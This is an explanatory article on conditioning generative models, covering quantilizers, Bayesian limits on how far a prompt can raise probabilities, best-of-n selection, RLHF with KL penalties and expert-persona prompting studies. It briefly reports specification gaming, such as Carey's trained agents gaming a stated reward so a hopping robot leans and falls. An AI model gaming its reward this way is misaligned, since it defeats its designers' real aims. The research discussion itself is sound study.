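# Conditioning a generative model to make excellent outputs likely

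## The problem of rare excellent outputs, and the proposal to condition

A generative model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, such as texts or images, and can produce new outputs in proportion to those probabilities. The best-known examples are the language models behind today's chatbots. Conditioning a model means giving it information that its probabilities then depend on, such as the opening of a text, an author's name, a date or a label. In 2022 a small group of AI safety researchers began to ask whether the right condition could make a model trained on ordinary human work routinely produce excellent work, without anyone having to generate and search through huge numbers of drafts.

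A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a starting text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the text is complete. This procedure is called sampling, and two samples from the same prompt usually differ.

The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over a vast collection of human writing and adjust it to give more probability to the tokens that actually followed. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose one research paper in ten thousand reports a breakthrough, but a model writes as though one in ten did. Compared with a model that has the frequency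 right, it predicts each breakthrough paper better by about 10 bits (units of base-2 logarithm) and every other paper worse by about 0.15 bits. Because breakthroughs are so rare, the gain averages a thousandth of a bit per paper, far less than the loss, so training corrects the overestimate. A model may contain the information needed to correct an author's mistake and still give most of its probability to the mistake, because such an author would have written it.

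A model's base distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to outputs before anyone adds the condition under discussion. Any single long text has a tiny probability under this distribution because there are so many possible texts. Quality depends on the total probability of all the texts that are good enough for the purpose.

### Drawing from the top of the distribution

An obvious remedy is to draw many outputs, score them and keep the best. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, analysed a careful version of this method in a 2016 workshop paper. She was concerned about safety, because a system that searches for the highest-scoring action tends to find actions that are scored wrongly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system tasked with making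 money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, takes a base distribution, a score, and a fraction q. It ranks the possible outputs by score, keeps the best ones that together hold a fraction q of the base probability, and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it returns a random member of the top tenth. With q = 1, it samples from the base distribution itself, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer restricted to outputs with nonzero base probability.

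The safety guarantee takes two lines to prove. Write p(x) for the base probability of an output x, and Q(x) for the probability that the quantilizer returns it. Discarding everything outside the top fraction and rescaling the rest multiplies no probability by more than 1/q, so Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q. Now let c(x) be any cost, zero or more, that the score leaves out, such as the damage from a market crash. Summing over all outputs gives

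Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(x)c(x).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if c is unknown. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent has at most 10 times the expected cost, and one that draws from the top 1 per cent has at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy under a limit of this kind.

The limit on the probability of disaster loosens quickly as q shrinks. If the base distribution produces a disastrous output once in a million draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten thousand. With q at one in a million, the limit is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

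Using a small fraction q also takes a lot of computation. The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to sample about 1/q outputs and return the one with the highest score. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), by Adam Jermyn, states that selection gains log(1/q) bits from 1/q samples. A thousand samples give about 10 bits, which means that an output can become at most about a thousand times more probable, and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. Jermyn, an alignment researcher (alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend), suspected that developers would gain more by spending the same money on a larger model and longer training.

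Experiments with quantilizers are few and small. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, built three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the designer's real aim. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, when the aim was to stay up and travel far. The agents that Carey trained to maximise the stated reward gamed it in all three tasks; the hopper leaned and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents. With q = 0.01, quantilizing also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopper task, but it did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the pinball task had 380 recorded games and the top 1 per cent is only about four.

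*When to use quantilization*, an essay built on the same formal framework, explains when the method suits a task. One requirement the essay takes from Taylor is that [doing slightly better than a human demonstrator] is enough.

 The requirement fails for much of what people most want from a powerful model.

### A one-in-a-billion result

A very valuable cure, proof or design might appear in only one in a billion outputs from the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would raise that probability to at most one in a million. Someone would have to draw about a billion outputs from the base distribution to expect to see the result once. At one cent each, they would cost $10 million. One person reading them at ten minutes each would take about 19,000 years, so an automatic score would have to select among them, and many of the billion will score well for bad reasons. Selecting this strongly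 also removes the safety guarantee, since the bound then allows a billion times the base distribution's expected cost.

The figure is an assumption for the sake of argument. Such probabilities are hard to measure because one has to wait for the rare event to occur. For a given problem, the true probability could be one in a thousand or practically zero.

Selection takes fewer draws when the work divides into stages that can be scored one at a time. If a project has ten stages, and someone draws ten versions of each and keeps the best, a hundred draws can make a particular sequence of stages up to ten billion times more probable. The upper bound on expected harm rises by the same factor, which is consistent with MIRI's report that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Many valuable results also can't be scored reliably partway through. For example, the first half of a wrong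 proof can look much like the first half of a correct one.

### Changing the question

The one-in-a-billion probability depends on the prompt, so a different prompt gives a different probability. The objection assumes that the base distribution is fixed.

Jermyn's post on quantilizers illustrates the idea with two prompts. The first describes "a good person" who wants to accomplish a certain task, and says that the person's plan follows. A single sample is then about as safe and about as powerful as the plan of a random good person. Jermyn thought such a model was very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. The second prompt adds three words to describe "a good and extremely capable person". Jermyn argued that a single sample can then reach the top end of human performance, without anyone having to draw and score a thousand drafts.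 This argument was based on how a good model ought to behave, without experimental evidence.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) distinguishes conditioning from a search for the best output. A condition restricts the model to worlds in which the condition holds, and the model weights those worlds by how probable they are, not by how well they score. If we ask for a great many paperclips, the likely continuation is that someone goes to a shop and buys them. So a condition helps only if the texts that satisfy it are typically excellent.

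Descriptions can also fit the wrong people. Jermyn noted that the prompts about good and extremely capable people would also fit people who merely think they are good or extremely capable. He was lukewarm about the approach. More capable authors can do more damage, if only by inventing something useful with consequences they did not foresee, and he concluded that a quantilizer built on a generative model is more dangerous to about the extent that it is more powerful. A reader commented on the post that this missed the purpose of quantilizers, which is to be safer than systems that are not generative models, on tasks that need little filtering.

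### From "Simulators" to predictive models

The strategy was already circulating before Jermyn wrote his two prompts. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, which appeared on the same day in July 2022, credits it to Janus, a pseudonymous writer whose essay "Simulators" followed that September. Janus distinguished the language model from the authors and characters whose words it produces. On this view, the model is like a set of physical laws and the prompt is like the initial state they act on, so one model can continue the writing of a fool or an expert without being either.

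Jermyn had by then published a more ambitious set of prompts. *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) assumes a model that remains accurate whatever the condition, and asks what one could get out of it. Three kinds of condition appear there:

- An author condition names or describes the writer. Jermyn's prompt introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", who then answers questions in an interview.
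- A date condition places the text at another time. Here the model has to supply a textbook written in the year 4000, after two thousand years in which humanity banned research into more capable AI and spent 2 per cent of its income on alignment.
- A success condition states that the work turned out well. Alice has solved 47 open problems, and three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions.

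Jermyn added the success condition to fix a weakness in the author condition, which is that Alice might just be overconfident. Listing unsolved problems among her successes could show that she is much better than the best humans, which a list of theorems that humans have already proved could not. The user can mention these problems without knowing their solutions.

One reader objected to the textbook example, seeing no reason to think that a text model would simulate two thousand years of history to write one book. The reader pointed to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Jermyn had already conceded part of this, writing that most of the exciting uses become much less plausible if the model is not robust to arbitrary conditions or cannot simulate long periods.

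*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, January 2023) turned these posts into a general account. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of cameras would show, where the "cameras" are the whole process by which events in the world become text in the training data. A prompt conditions the model on the existence of certain text. The model infers which hidden causes (such as an author, a date or a setting) most probably produced that text, and predicts what else they would produce. For example, one could show the model a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation from a year later. To answer well, the model has to work out what the researcher did in between.

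They call such a condition an observation conditional, because it fixes only what someone observed or wrote. For example, a prompt can state that experts checked a proof, but this doesn't make the proof correct. They said they were aiming for human-level and slightly superhuman work, a more modest goal than a textbook from the year 4000. They focused much of their attention on the danger that the model might predict the writing of another AI system instead of a human's.

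Their broad definition of conditioning includes some kinds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples or rewards, as long as the result is still a conditional version of the pretrained distribution. They were unsure how well the idea of a pure predictor describes models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer. That doubt matters more now, because nearly every model that companies sell as an assistant has had some kind of post-training.

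### Capability gained, or optimization moved

Hubinger and colleagues accept Janus's thesis that a predictor can produce the behaviour of agents with any aims and any degree of skill, up to a limit set by the model's capability. Whether conditioning works depends largely on that limit, because a condition adds no training and little information beyond its own few words. If the model can already do excellent work but ordinary prompts don't elicit it, a short description can do so with almost no extra effort, and the objection from rare outputs becomes much weaker.

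Otherwise, someone has done the work of improvement elsewhere. The commenter on Jermyn's post who defended the purpose of quantilizers also suggested avoiding repeated selection by training a student model on outputs that have already passed the filter. Each later sample from the student takes little compute, but someone first had to draw and score the drafts. Quality labels in training data likewise require people or programs to do the grading. Choosing a prompt can also involve selection. If a user tried a thousand prompts and kept the one with the best results, that choice supplies up to 10 bits of selection before the prompt is used again.

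## How far a condition can raise a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, sets an upper limit on what a condition can do. Let E be the event that the model produces an excellent output, and C the event that the condition holds. P(E) is the base probability of an excellent output, and P(E|C) is its probability given the condition. One can compute the probability that both happen in either order, as P(C)P(E|C) or as P(E)P(C|E). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(C) gives

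P(E|C) = P(E) P(C|E) / P(C).

Conditioning on C multiplies the probability of an excellent output, E, by P(C|E)/P(C). The numerator is the fraction of excellent outputs that satisfy the condition, which can't exceed 1, so the multiplier can't exceed 1/P(C). A condition that one output in a hundred satisfies can make excellent outputs at most a hundred times more probable.

A rare condition may not raise the probability of excellent work at all. About one text in ninety was written on a Tuesday in February, but excellent work is presumably as common among those texts as among any others. P(C|E) then equals P(C), and the gain is 1.

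The ceiling also determines how improbable a condition must be to produce very rare results. If a result appears once in a billion base samples, raising its probability to 5 per cent means multiplying it by 50 million, so the condition can have a probability of at most one in 50 million. If the word "expert" fits one author in a hundred, conditioning on it could raise the result's probability to at most one in ten million. A user can add details to make the condition rarer, but a model may then give more weight to other explanations for such an improbable condition.

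### An expert's proof

Suppose experts make up 1 per cent of the authors who attempt a certain kind of proof. An expert's attempt is excellent 5 per cent of the time, and anyone else's is excellent 0.01 per cent of the time. The base probability of an excellent proof is then

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000599,

or about 0.06 per cent. If a prompt makes the model certain that an expert is writing, the probability rises to 5 per cent, a gain of about 83. The ceiling is 100, because P(C) is 0.01. The gain falls short of it because non-experts write about 17 per cent of the excellent proofs, and naming an expert rules those out.

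The condition reduces the average number of samples needed to get one excellent proof from about 1,670 to 20. Someone still has to check the results, since 19 in 20 of the expert's attempts are not excellent, and a batch of 20 has only a 64 per cent chance of containing one that is.

The gain depends heavily on how much worse the other authors are. If non-experts succeeded 1 per cent of the time, naming an expert would raise the probability of success by a factor of only about 5. The figures also have to be the model's own probabilities, which may differ from those of real authors because a model can learn to write like an expert without learning to prove things as well. If its imitation of an expert succeeds 0.5 per cent of the time, the gain is still a factor of about 34, but each success takes 200 samples on average.

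A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do slightly better than the original prompt. Its top hundredth would include every excellent proof, regardless of author, so it would return one about 6 per cent of the time. Unlike the prompt, though, it needs a reliable score and roughly a hundred draws for each output.

### The same ceiling for harm

Nothing in the derivation requires E to be good. For any single output x, the same rule gives

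p(x|C) = p(x) P(C|x) / P(C) ≤ p(x) / P(C).

A quantilizer satisfies the same inequality with q in place of P(C), so Taylor's bound also applies to conditioning. If a cost is never negative, conditioning on C multiplies its expected value by at most 1/P(C), which is 100 when the prompt in the example names an expert.

How much a condition raises the probability of harmful outputs depends on who usually writes them. Suppose experts write 1 per cent of all proofs but 90 per cent of the wrong proofs that are subtle enough to fool a reviewer. Naming an expert as the author then makes those wrong proofs 90 times more probable, a larger increase than for excellent proofs.

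The restriction to costs of zero or more also matters, because it excludes unscored benefits. Ordinary human work has some of these, and in the base distribution they may offset the unscored harm. A condition could remove the benefits while leaving the harm. Carey proved that if the unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, any strategy except exact imitation of the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly. Conditioning changes the model's distribution, so a conditioned model has no guarantee in that case either.

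### A prompt as a quantilizer

Ryan Carey applied this reasoning to language models in an online comment. He wrote that one can treat a model such as GPT-3 as a quantilizer because it generates human-like text, with q being the probability that a human would have written the prompt. That probability is very low, so he considered any guarantee of this kind very weak.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a prompt has thirty tokens and each contributes about 3 bits of improbability. The prompt then has a probability of around 10⁻²⁷, so conditioning on it can raise an outcome's probability by a factor of at most about 10²⁷. A disaster with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸ could become a certainty without breaking this bound.

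Most prompts change probabilities by far less than this, because most of a prompt's improbability comes from its exact wording. Suppose an expert would open a text with these thirty tokens with probability 10⁻²⁵, and any other author with probability 10⁻²⁷. Both numbers are tiny because either author could have begun in many other ways. They affect the model's estimate of who is writing only through their ratio, the likelihood ratio, which here is 100. If the odds that the author is an expert were 1 to 99 before the prompt, they are about even after it.

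If the opening affects the proof only through what it reveals about the author, the chance of an excellent proof rises by a factor of 42, to about 2.5 per cent. The maximum possible factor is about 5 × 10²⁶. Conditioning on C multiplies the probability of an output x by P(C|x)/P(C), and both of these probabilities are small because the wording of the opening is improbable.

The probability of outputs that depend on the prompt's exact wording can rise much further. For example, a text that quotes the opening sentence hardly ever occurs unless that sentence is in the prompt. That increase is harmless, but a prompt that names a dangerous virus also makes detailed text about that virus far more probable. The bound is the same enormous number in both cases.

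Averaging over wordings would restore a useful guarantee, at least in theory. If we picked at random from all the openings that imply an expert author, in proportion to their base probabilities, and those openings had a total probability of one in a hundred, the expected harm would be at most 100 times that of the base distribution. But users write one particular prompt, often after trying several, and a bound on the average doesn't limit the harm from that prompt. Bounding that harm would require knowing how much more often harmful texts begin with that opening than texts in general do, which is hard to measure for rare disasters.

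So Carey's remark is right about the guarantee, but the tiny q is a poor measure of how far a prompt moves the model.

### Comparison with best-of-n

Selection has a ceiling of the same form, since best-of-n can make an output at most n times more probable.

This ceiling concerns the outputs that gain the most. To describe the average change, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution Q and a base distribution p, it is

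D(Q‖p) = Σ Q(x) log[Q(x)/p(x)].

The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Base-2 logarithms give the divergence in bits. Papers on this subject mostly use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.

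For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n nats. Suppose we rank all possible outputs by score and let u be the fraction of base probability at or below a given output, so the best output has u = 1 and a median one has u = 0.5. A drawn output is selected if the other n−1 draws all fall below it, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Since an output has n chances to be drawn, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. When n is 100, the very best outputs become 100 times more probable, those at the 99th percentile become about 37 times more probable, and median ones are almost never selected. Among selected outputs, the average of log u is −1/n, so the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 100, this is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for the outputs that gain the most.

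This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers gave it as the exact value. Their simplest counterexample to the formula being exact is a model with two equally probable outputs, one good and one bad. However many samples someone draws, the good output can't become more than twice as probable, so the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when outputs have distinct scores and each is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to include the same one twice.

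The error can also be large for long texts if the score is only pass or fail. In the proof example, selection can at most make success certain, which raises its probability by a factor of 1,670, or 10.7 bits. Once a batch almost always contains an excellent proof, drawing more samples adds almost nothing.

A condition's KL divergence can't exceed log[1/P(C)], because no output's log probability rises by more than that. But a small KL divergence is compatible with a very large change in the probability of something rare. Suppose a disaster has a base probability of one in a million. If no output may become more than twice as probable (a ceiling of 1 bit), the disaster's probability is at most two in a million. If only the KL divergence is limited to 1 bit, the disaster's probability can reach nearly 7 per cent. Beirami and colleagues, like much of the field, value a small KL divergence as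 a sign that a model has kept most of its original abilities, but it is much less useful as a protection against rare harms.

Selection still improves typical quality. Beirami and colleagues also studied the win rate, which is how often the selected output scores higher than a single fresh sample from the base model. For n samples, it is at most n/(n+1), because each of the n+1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best and the selector has n of them. Twenty samples therefore allow a win rate of up to 95 per cent. According to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), best-of-n with an imperfect learned score stays close to the best win rate possible for any method that only samples and scores, but falls short of the best possible average reward. When excellent work is very rare, a high win rate is a modest achievement, since it only means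 beating a typical draw.

The two methods also differ in when the work happens. A thousand excellent proofs would take about 1.67 million samples from the base model in the example, but only 20,000 after naming an expert. That reduction is possible because developers had already trained the model on enough expert work to recognise and reproduce it. They do this training once, however many proofs the model then writes, while selection requires the same amount of sampling again for every proof.

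Developers can also move the computation that selection requires into training. Beirami and colleagues mention that Llama 2, a language model from Meta, was trained further on outputs chosen by best-of-n, and that several research groups have trained models to reproduce the results of selection in one draw. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an upper bound on the reward lost when one response from a trained model replaces the best of K responses from the model that supplied its training data. The bound loosens as K grows and depends on how well training went, so a single draw is not guaranteed to match heavy selection.

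### Fine-tuning as conditioning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to increase its expected reward. If they did only this, the ideal model would always write the single text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly, because giving any probability to a second-best text lowers the expected reward. The forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives an example from earlier work in which a model received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and no extra reward for repeating it. The model ended up writing very similar texts that repeated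 the word as often as possible.

To prevent this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Training then looks for the distribution Q that maximises

E[r(x)] − β D(Q‖p),

where E[r(x)] is the average reward of outputs drawn from Q, p is the pretrained model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible Q is

Q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

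where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof consists of substituting Q* into the objective, which turns it into β log Z − β D(Q‖Q*). The first term doesn't depend on Q. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, and that happens only when Q equals Q*. The result is older than language models, and researchers still rely on it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), for example, repeats the proof for the sequences of states that an AI agent passes through.

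This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for a condition, p(x)P(C|x)/P(C). The pretrained model supplies the starting probabilities p(x), exp(r(x)/β) corresponds to P(C|x), and Z corresponds to P(C). If the reward is β times the logarithm of P(C|x), the two distributions are identical. For example, a ban on swear words gives probability zero to every text that contains one and scales up the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. Fine-tuning can reach this distribution, but Korbak and colleagues point out that one can also sample from it without any training, by discarding each text that breaks the rule and drawing again.

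The probability of success depends strongly on β. In the proof example, let an excellent proof earn a reward of 1 and everything else 0. With β = 0.2, ideal fine-tuning multiplies the odds of success by e⁵ (about 148), and the model succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰ (about 22,000), and the model succeeds 93 per cent of the time. Halving β squares the factor, which is like counting the same evidence twice. The increase is also limited, because if rewards differ by at most R, no output can become more than exp(R/β) times more probable. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards partly for this reason.

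The mathematics allows any penalty strength β, but only some values correspond to learning a believable fact. A reader of that work suspected that developers normally use a penalty much weaker than the Bayesian reading requires, as though the model had seen every example fifty times. *Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* argues that conditioning on a high rating still produces something like the variety of the original texts, while training with such a weak penalty removes any variation that might lower the reward. On this view, the trained model is more like an agent steering the text towards preferred outcomes than a predictor of human writing.

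Even with a suitable β, the theorem describes the ideal end of training, which a real model may not reach. Korbak and colleagues accept that the network may be unable to represent the target distribution. Rare successes are another obstacle. If only one attempt in 1,670 is excellent, most early batches may contain nothing to reward. In an extreme case, the model is rewarded for writing down the prime factors of a very large number. The condition is clear, and a computer can check an answer in moments, but the model might never produce a correct one to learn from.

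It can also be unclear which condition a reward represents. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a reward for having a cat in a camera picture, whose meaning is obvious, with a reward for pictures that people find beautiful. The second could lead the model to predict a more beautiful world, or to predict someone who wants the rater's approval. They suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has some definite property, and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. This would match the formula more closely, but the answers would only be as good as people's judgement.

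The experimental evidence is mixed. Developers sometimes leave out the penalty and stop training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit. Hubinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty gave more of the measured reward at the same KL divergence, but no more of the true reward. They don't think the theorem strictly covers early stopping, though they suspect that the difference matters little in practice. They are more concerned that fine-tuned models tend to settle on one rewarded style and neglect others that are just as good, because an exact conditional distribution would keep the alternatives. Korbak and colleagues also mention that the expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, which their account doesn't explain.

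Some readers of the forum version questioned whether staying close to the pretrained model is desirable. One argued that a system should usually give the answer it considers best, not a random good one. This reader added that people who want variety should reward it directly, and that closeness to web text is only a convenient substitute. Another replied that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on complex questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, so the penalty limits the damage from bad feedback. It also lets people interpret the trained model as a predictor under a particular condition. The forum version's author traced much of the disagreement to what people want from a language model. The pretrained distribution may be only a useful starting point for a system that makes decisions, but staying close to it may be valuable in itself for a system that answers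 questions from human knowledge.

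## Prompts that name an expert author

A prompt that names an expert can help only if the model has learned to write differently for different authors. Pretraining encourages this because signs of an author's skill, such as vocabulary, structure and kinds of mistakes, help the model predict the rest of a text. For example, people who make one elementary error tend to make others.

We can describe the result as a mixture of authors. If a stands for a kind of author, the probability of a continuation x is

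p(x | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) p(x | a, prompt).

A model's output depends on its estimate of who is writing and on what such a person would write next. A neural network doesn't have to store these as separate numbers, but a good predictor has to behave roughly as if it did. If a prompt leaves a 9 per cent chance that the author is an expert, about nine samples in a hundred continue as an expert would. The model also conditions on each sentence it has already sampled, so an early blunder makes later ones more likely.

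### Buggy code in the prompt

An early experiment used Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave it 158 short programming problems and ran each answer through a set of tests. Some prompts began with three other problems and their correct solutions, some began with three solutions that each contained a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, and some had no examples.

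Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which reviews cases where larger models do worse in some respect, treats the gap as unwanted imitation, since buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code. This would also explain why the gap grows with model size, since a larger model is probably better both at telling careful programmers from careless ones and at writing like the careful ones.

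The bugs might instead have worsened the model's output because they were unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because the training data contained plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

Some prompts included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs, but this helped only a little. Codex was a next-token predictor with no special training to follow instructions, so the comment was just more text to continue, and a programmer who asks for correct code may still write bugs. Codex also wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained no examples. By default it apparently imitated an ordinary programmer, and adding a few correct solutions to the prompt improved its code.

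### The skill variable in a chess model

Chess can be studied more closely because players have numerical Elo ratings and a program can measure how well a model plays. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in records of 16 million games between human players. The records included the moves but not the ratings, and nobody told the models the rules.

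Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the white player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. With the larger model's activations, it was right 90.5 per cent of the time. A probe on the same network with random weights was right 69.3 per cent of the time, so part of the score requires no learned knowledge of chess, but the difference is large.

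A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether this model used its estimate of skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players to get a "skill vector". Adding this vector to the activations should make the model play as if the players were strong, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The model played 5,000 games in each setting against the weakest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program.

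From the normal starting position, the larger model had a win rate of 69.6 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Subtracting the skill vector reduced this to 11.9 per cent, while adding the vector raised it only to 72.3 per cent. Karvonen's explanation for the small gain is that the average player in the training games was rated 1,690, above the model's own strength. In an ordinary game, the model was already imitating players at least as strong as itself.

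When each game began with 20 random moves, the larger model's win rate fell to 16.7 per cent. Adding the skill vector raised it to 43.2 per cent, recovering about half of the loss. The smaller model's win rate rose from 15.7 to 31.3 per cent. When Karvonen applied the probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4 per cent of them as low-skill play. The random moves had apparently led the model to represent the players as weak and predict weak moves.

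This is the best evidence that a hidden estimate of the author's skill can limit a model's performance, and that changing the estimate can remove the limit. The vector recovered ability the model already had, but did not make it play better than the players in its training games. Karvonen also changed the activations directly, which a user cannot do with a prompt.

### Claiming skill and showing it

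The chess moves and the code examples were samples of the author's work. A prompt that names an expert usually contains only a claim of expertise, which an overconfident author could also make. Jermyn called the overconfident version of his simulated researcher "Confused Alice".

The earlier proof example, in which an expert's attempt is excellent 5 per cent of the time, illustrates the difference. Suppose an expert is ten times as likely as anyone else to open by claiming to be a leading authority. Opening with that claim then raises the probability of an expert author from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and the probability of an excellent proof from 0.06 per cent to about 0.47 per cent. Repeating the claim in stronger words adds little, because most people who would make it once would also make it three times.

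Now suppose the prompt shows three correct solutions to hard problems, each of which an expert would solve half the time and anyone else one time in twenty. Each solution has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of an expert author. If success on one problem doesn't depend on success on another once we know whether the author is an expert, the three together have a ratio of 1,000. The probability that the author is an expert rises to 91 per cent, and the probability of an excellent proof to more than 4.5 per cent.

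Jermyn's remedy for Confused Alice is to list theorems that she has proved. As he noted, this works only to the extent that mathematical ability correlates with ability in alignment research. Unless the prompt includes the proofs, the list is also only a claim, and the more impressive it is, the more likely the text is fiction or a mistake.

Jermyn therefore suggested starting the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them. A proof that passes is evidence of skill, and it stays in the text for the model to condition on. But if a proof fails, the user has to discard the sample and draw another, which is selection. For an open problem, every sample may fail. The user could instead put existing good work in the prompt, but someone must already have produced it. Chen and colleagues could show Codex correct solutions because people had already written them.

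### Expert labels and chatbots

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, users began telling it to act as an expert. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) automated the practice in *ExpertPrompting*. For each of 52,000 instructions, they had GPT-3.5 write a description of an ideal expert and then answer as that person. For a question about the structure of the atom, for example, the expert was a physicist with "an in-depth understanding of the composition and structure of atoms". They used GPT-4 to compare the answers to 500 of the instructions with answers given without a description. GPT-4 rated the expert's answer better in 48.5 per cent of cases and the ordinary one better in 23 per cent.

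The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words compared with 108. Xu and colleagues took the length as a possible sign of thoroughness, but automated judges can reward length for its own sake.

The descriptions also contained much more than a claim of expertise. In one of the examples given to GPT-3.5 as a guide, the instruction was to list five effects of deforestation, and the expert's description already named five. The physicist's description mentioned the strong nuclear force, which appeared in the expert's answer but not in the ordinary one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from outlining the answer first, which has little to do with who the author is.

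*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, June 2024) tested whether expert prompts make answers more accurate. It used six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and 750 reasoning questions picked by hand to avoid the errors common in benchmarks. Accuracy improved by about 1 per cent on average, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). This doesn't directly contradict Xu and colleagues' earlier result, because they measured GPT-4's preferences, and expert prompts may make answers read better without making them more accurate.

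The 2024 tests also varied how the prompt described the user. Earlier work had reported that models give worse answers to users who seem uneducated. A predictor might do this if people simplify or take less care when writing for such readers. Accuracy fell by about 1 per cent whether the prompt described the user as very educated or very uneducated, and neither change was significant.

#### Gains from specific experts

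Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Principled Personas*. They reviewed 21 earlier papers and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI's models, and that some had no comparison with a prompt that left out the persona (the role or character assigned to the model). They tested nine openly available models on 27 tasks with definite answers, from law to geometry.

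Naming an expert improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B with an expert chosen to suit each question, such as an expert in ancient history. It improved on 37 per cent of the tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B with very narrow experts lost accuracy on 22 per cent of the tasks and gained accuracy on half as many.

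On average, accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points with each step from a broad expert to a narrower one, but by only 0.2 points with each step from an unrelated field to a related field to the right field. If the label worked by conveying to the model what the author knows, we would expect the field to matter more. Another model wrote the narrow labels after reading each question, so a label such as "properties of the ceiling function" may work partly as a hint about the solution.

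Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested irrelevant details. They gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and compared the worst result in each group with the plain prompt. The difference was significant on 14 to 59 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the detail, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the typical effect, but performance also fell significantly on average. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest models.

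These results make small gains from expert prompts hard to interpret. If mentioning a favourite colour can change accuracy by several points, a one-point gain may come from the wording rather than the expertise, especially if a person or an automatic prompt search has tried many personas and kept the best.

#### More depth, less clarity

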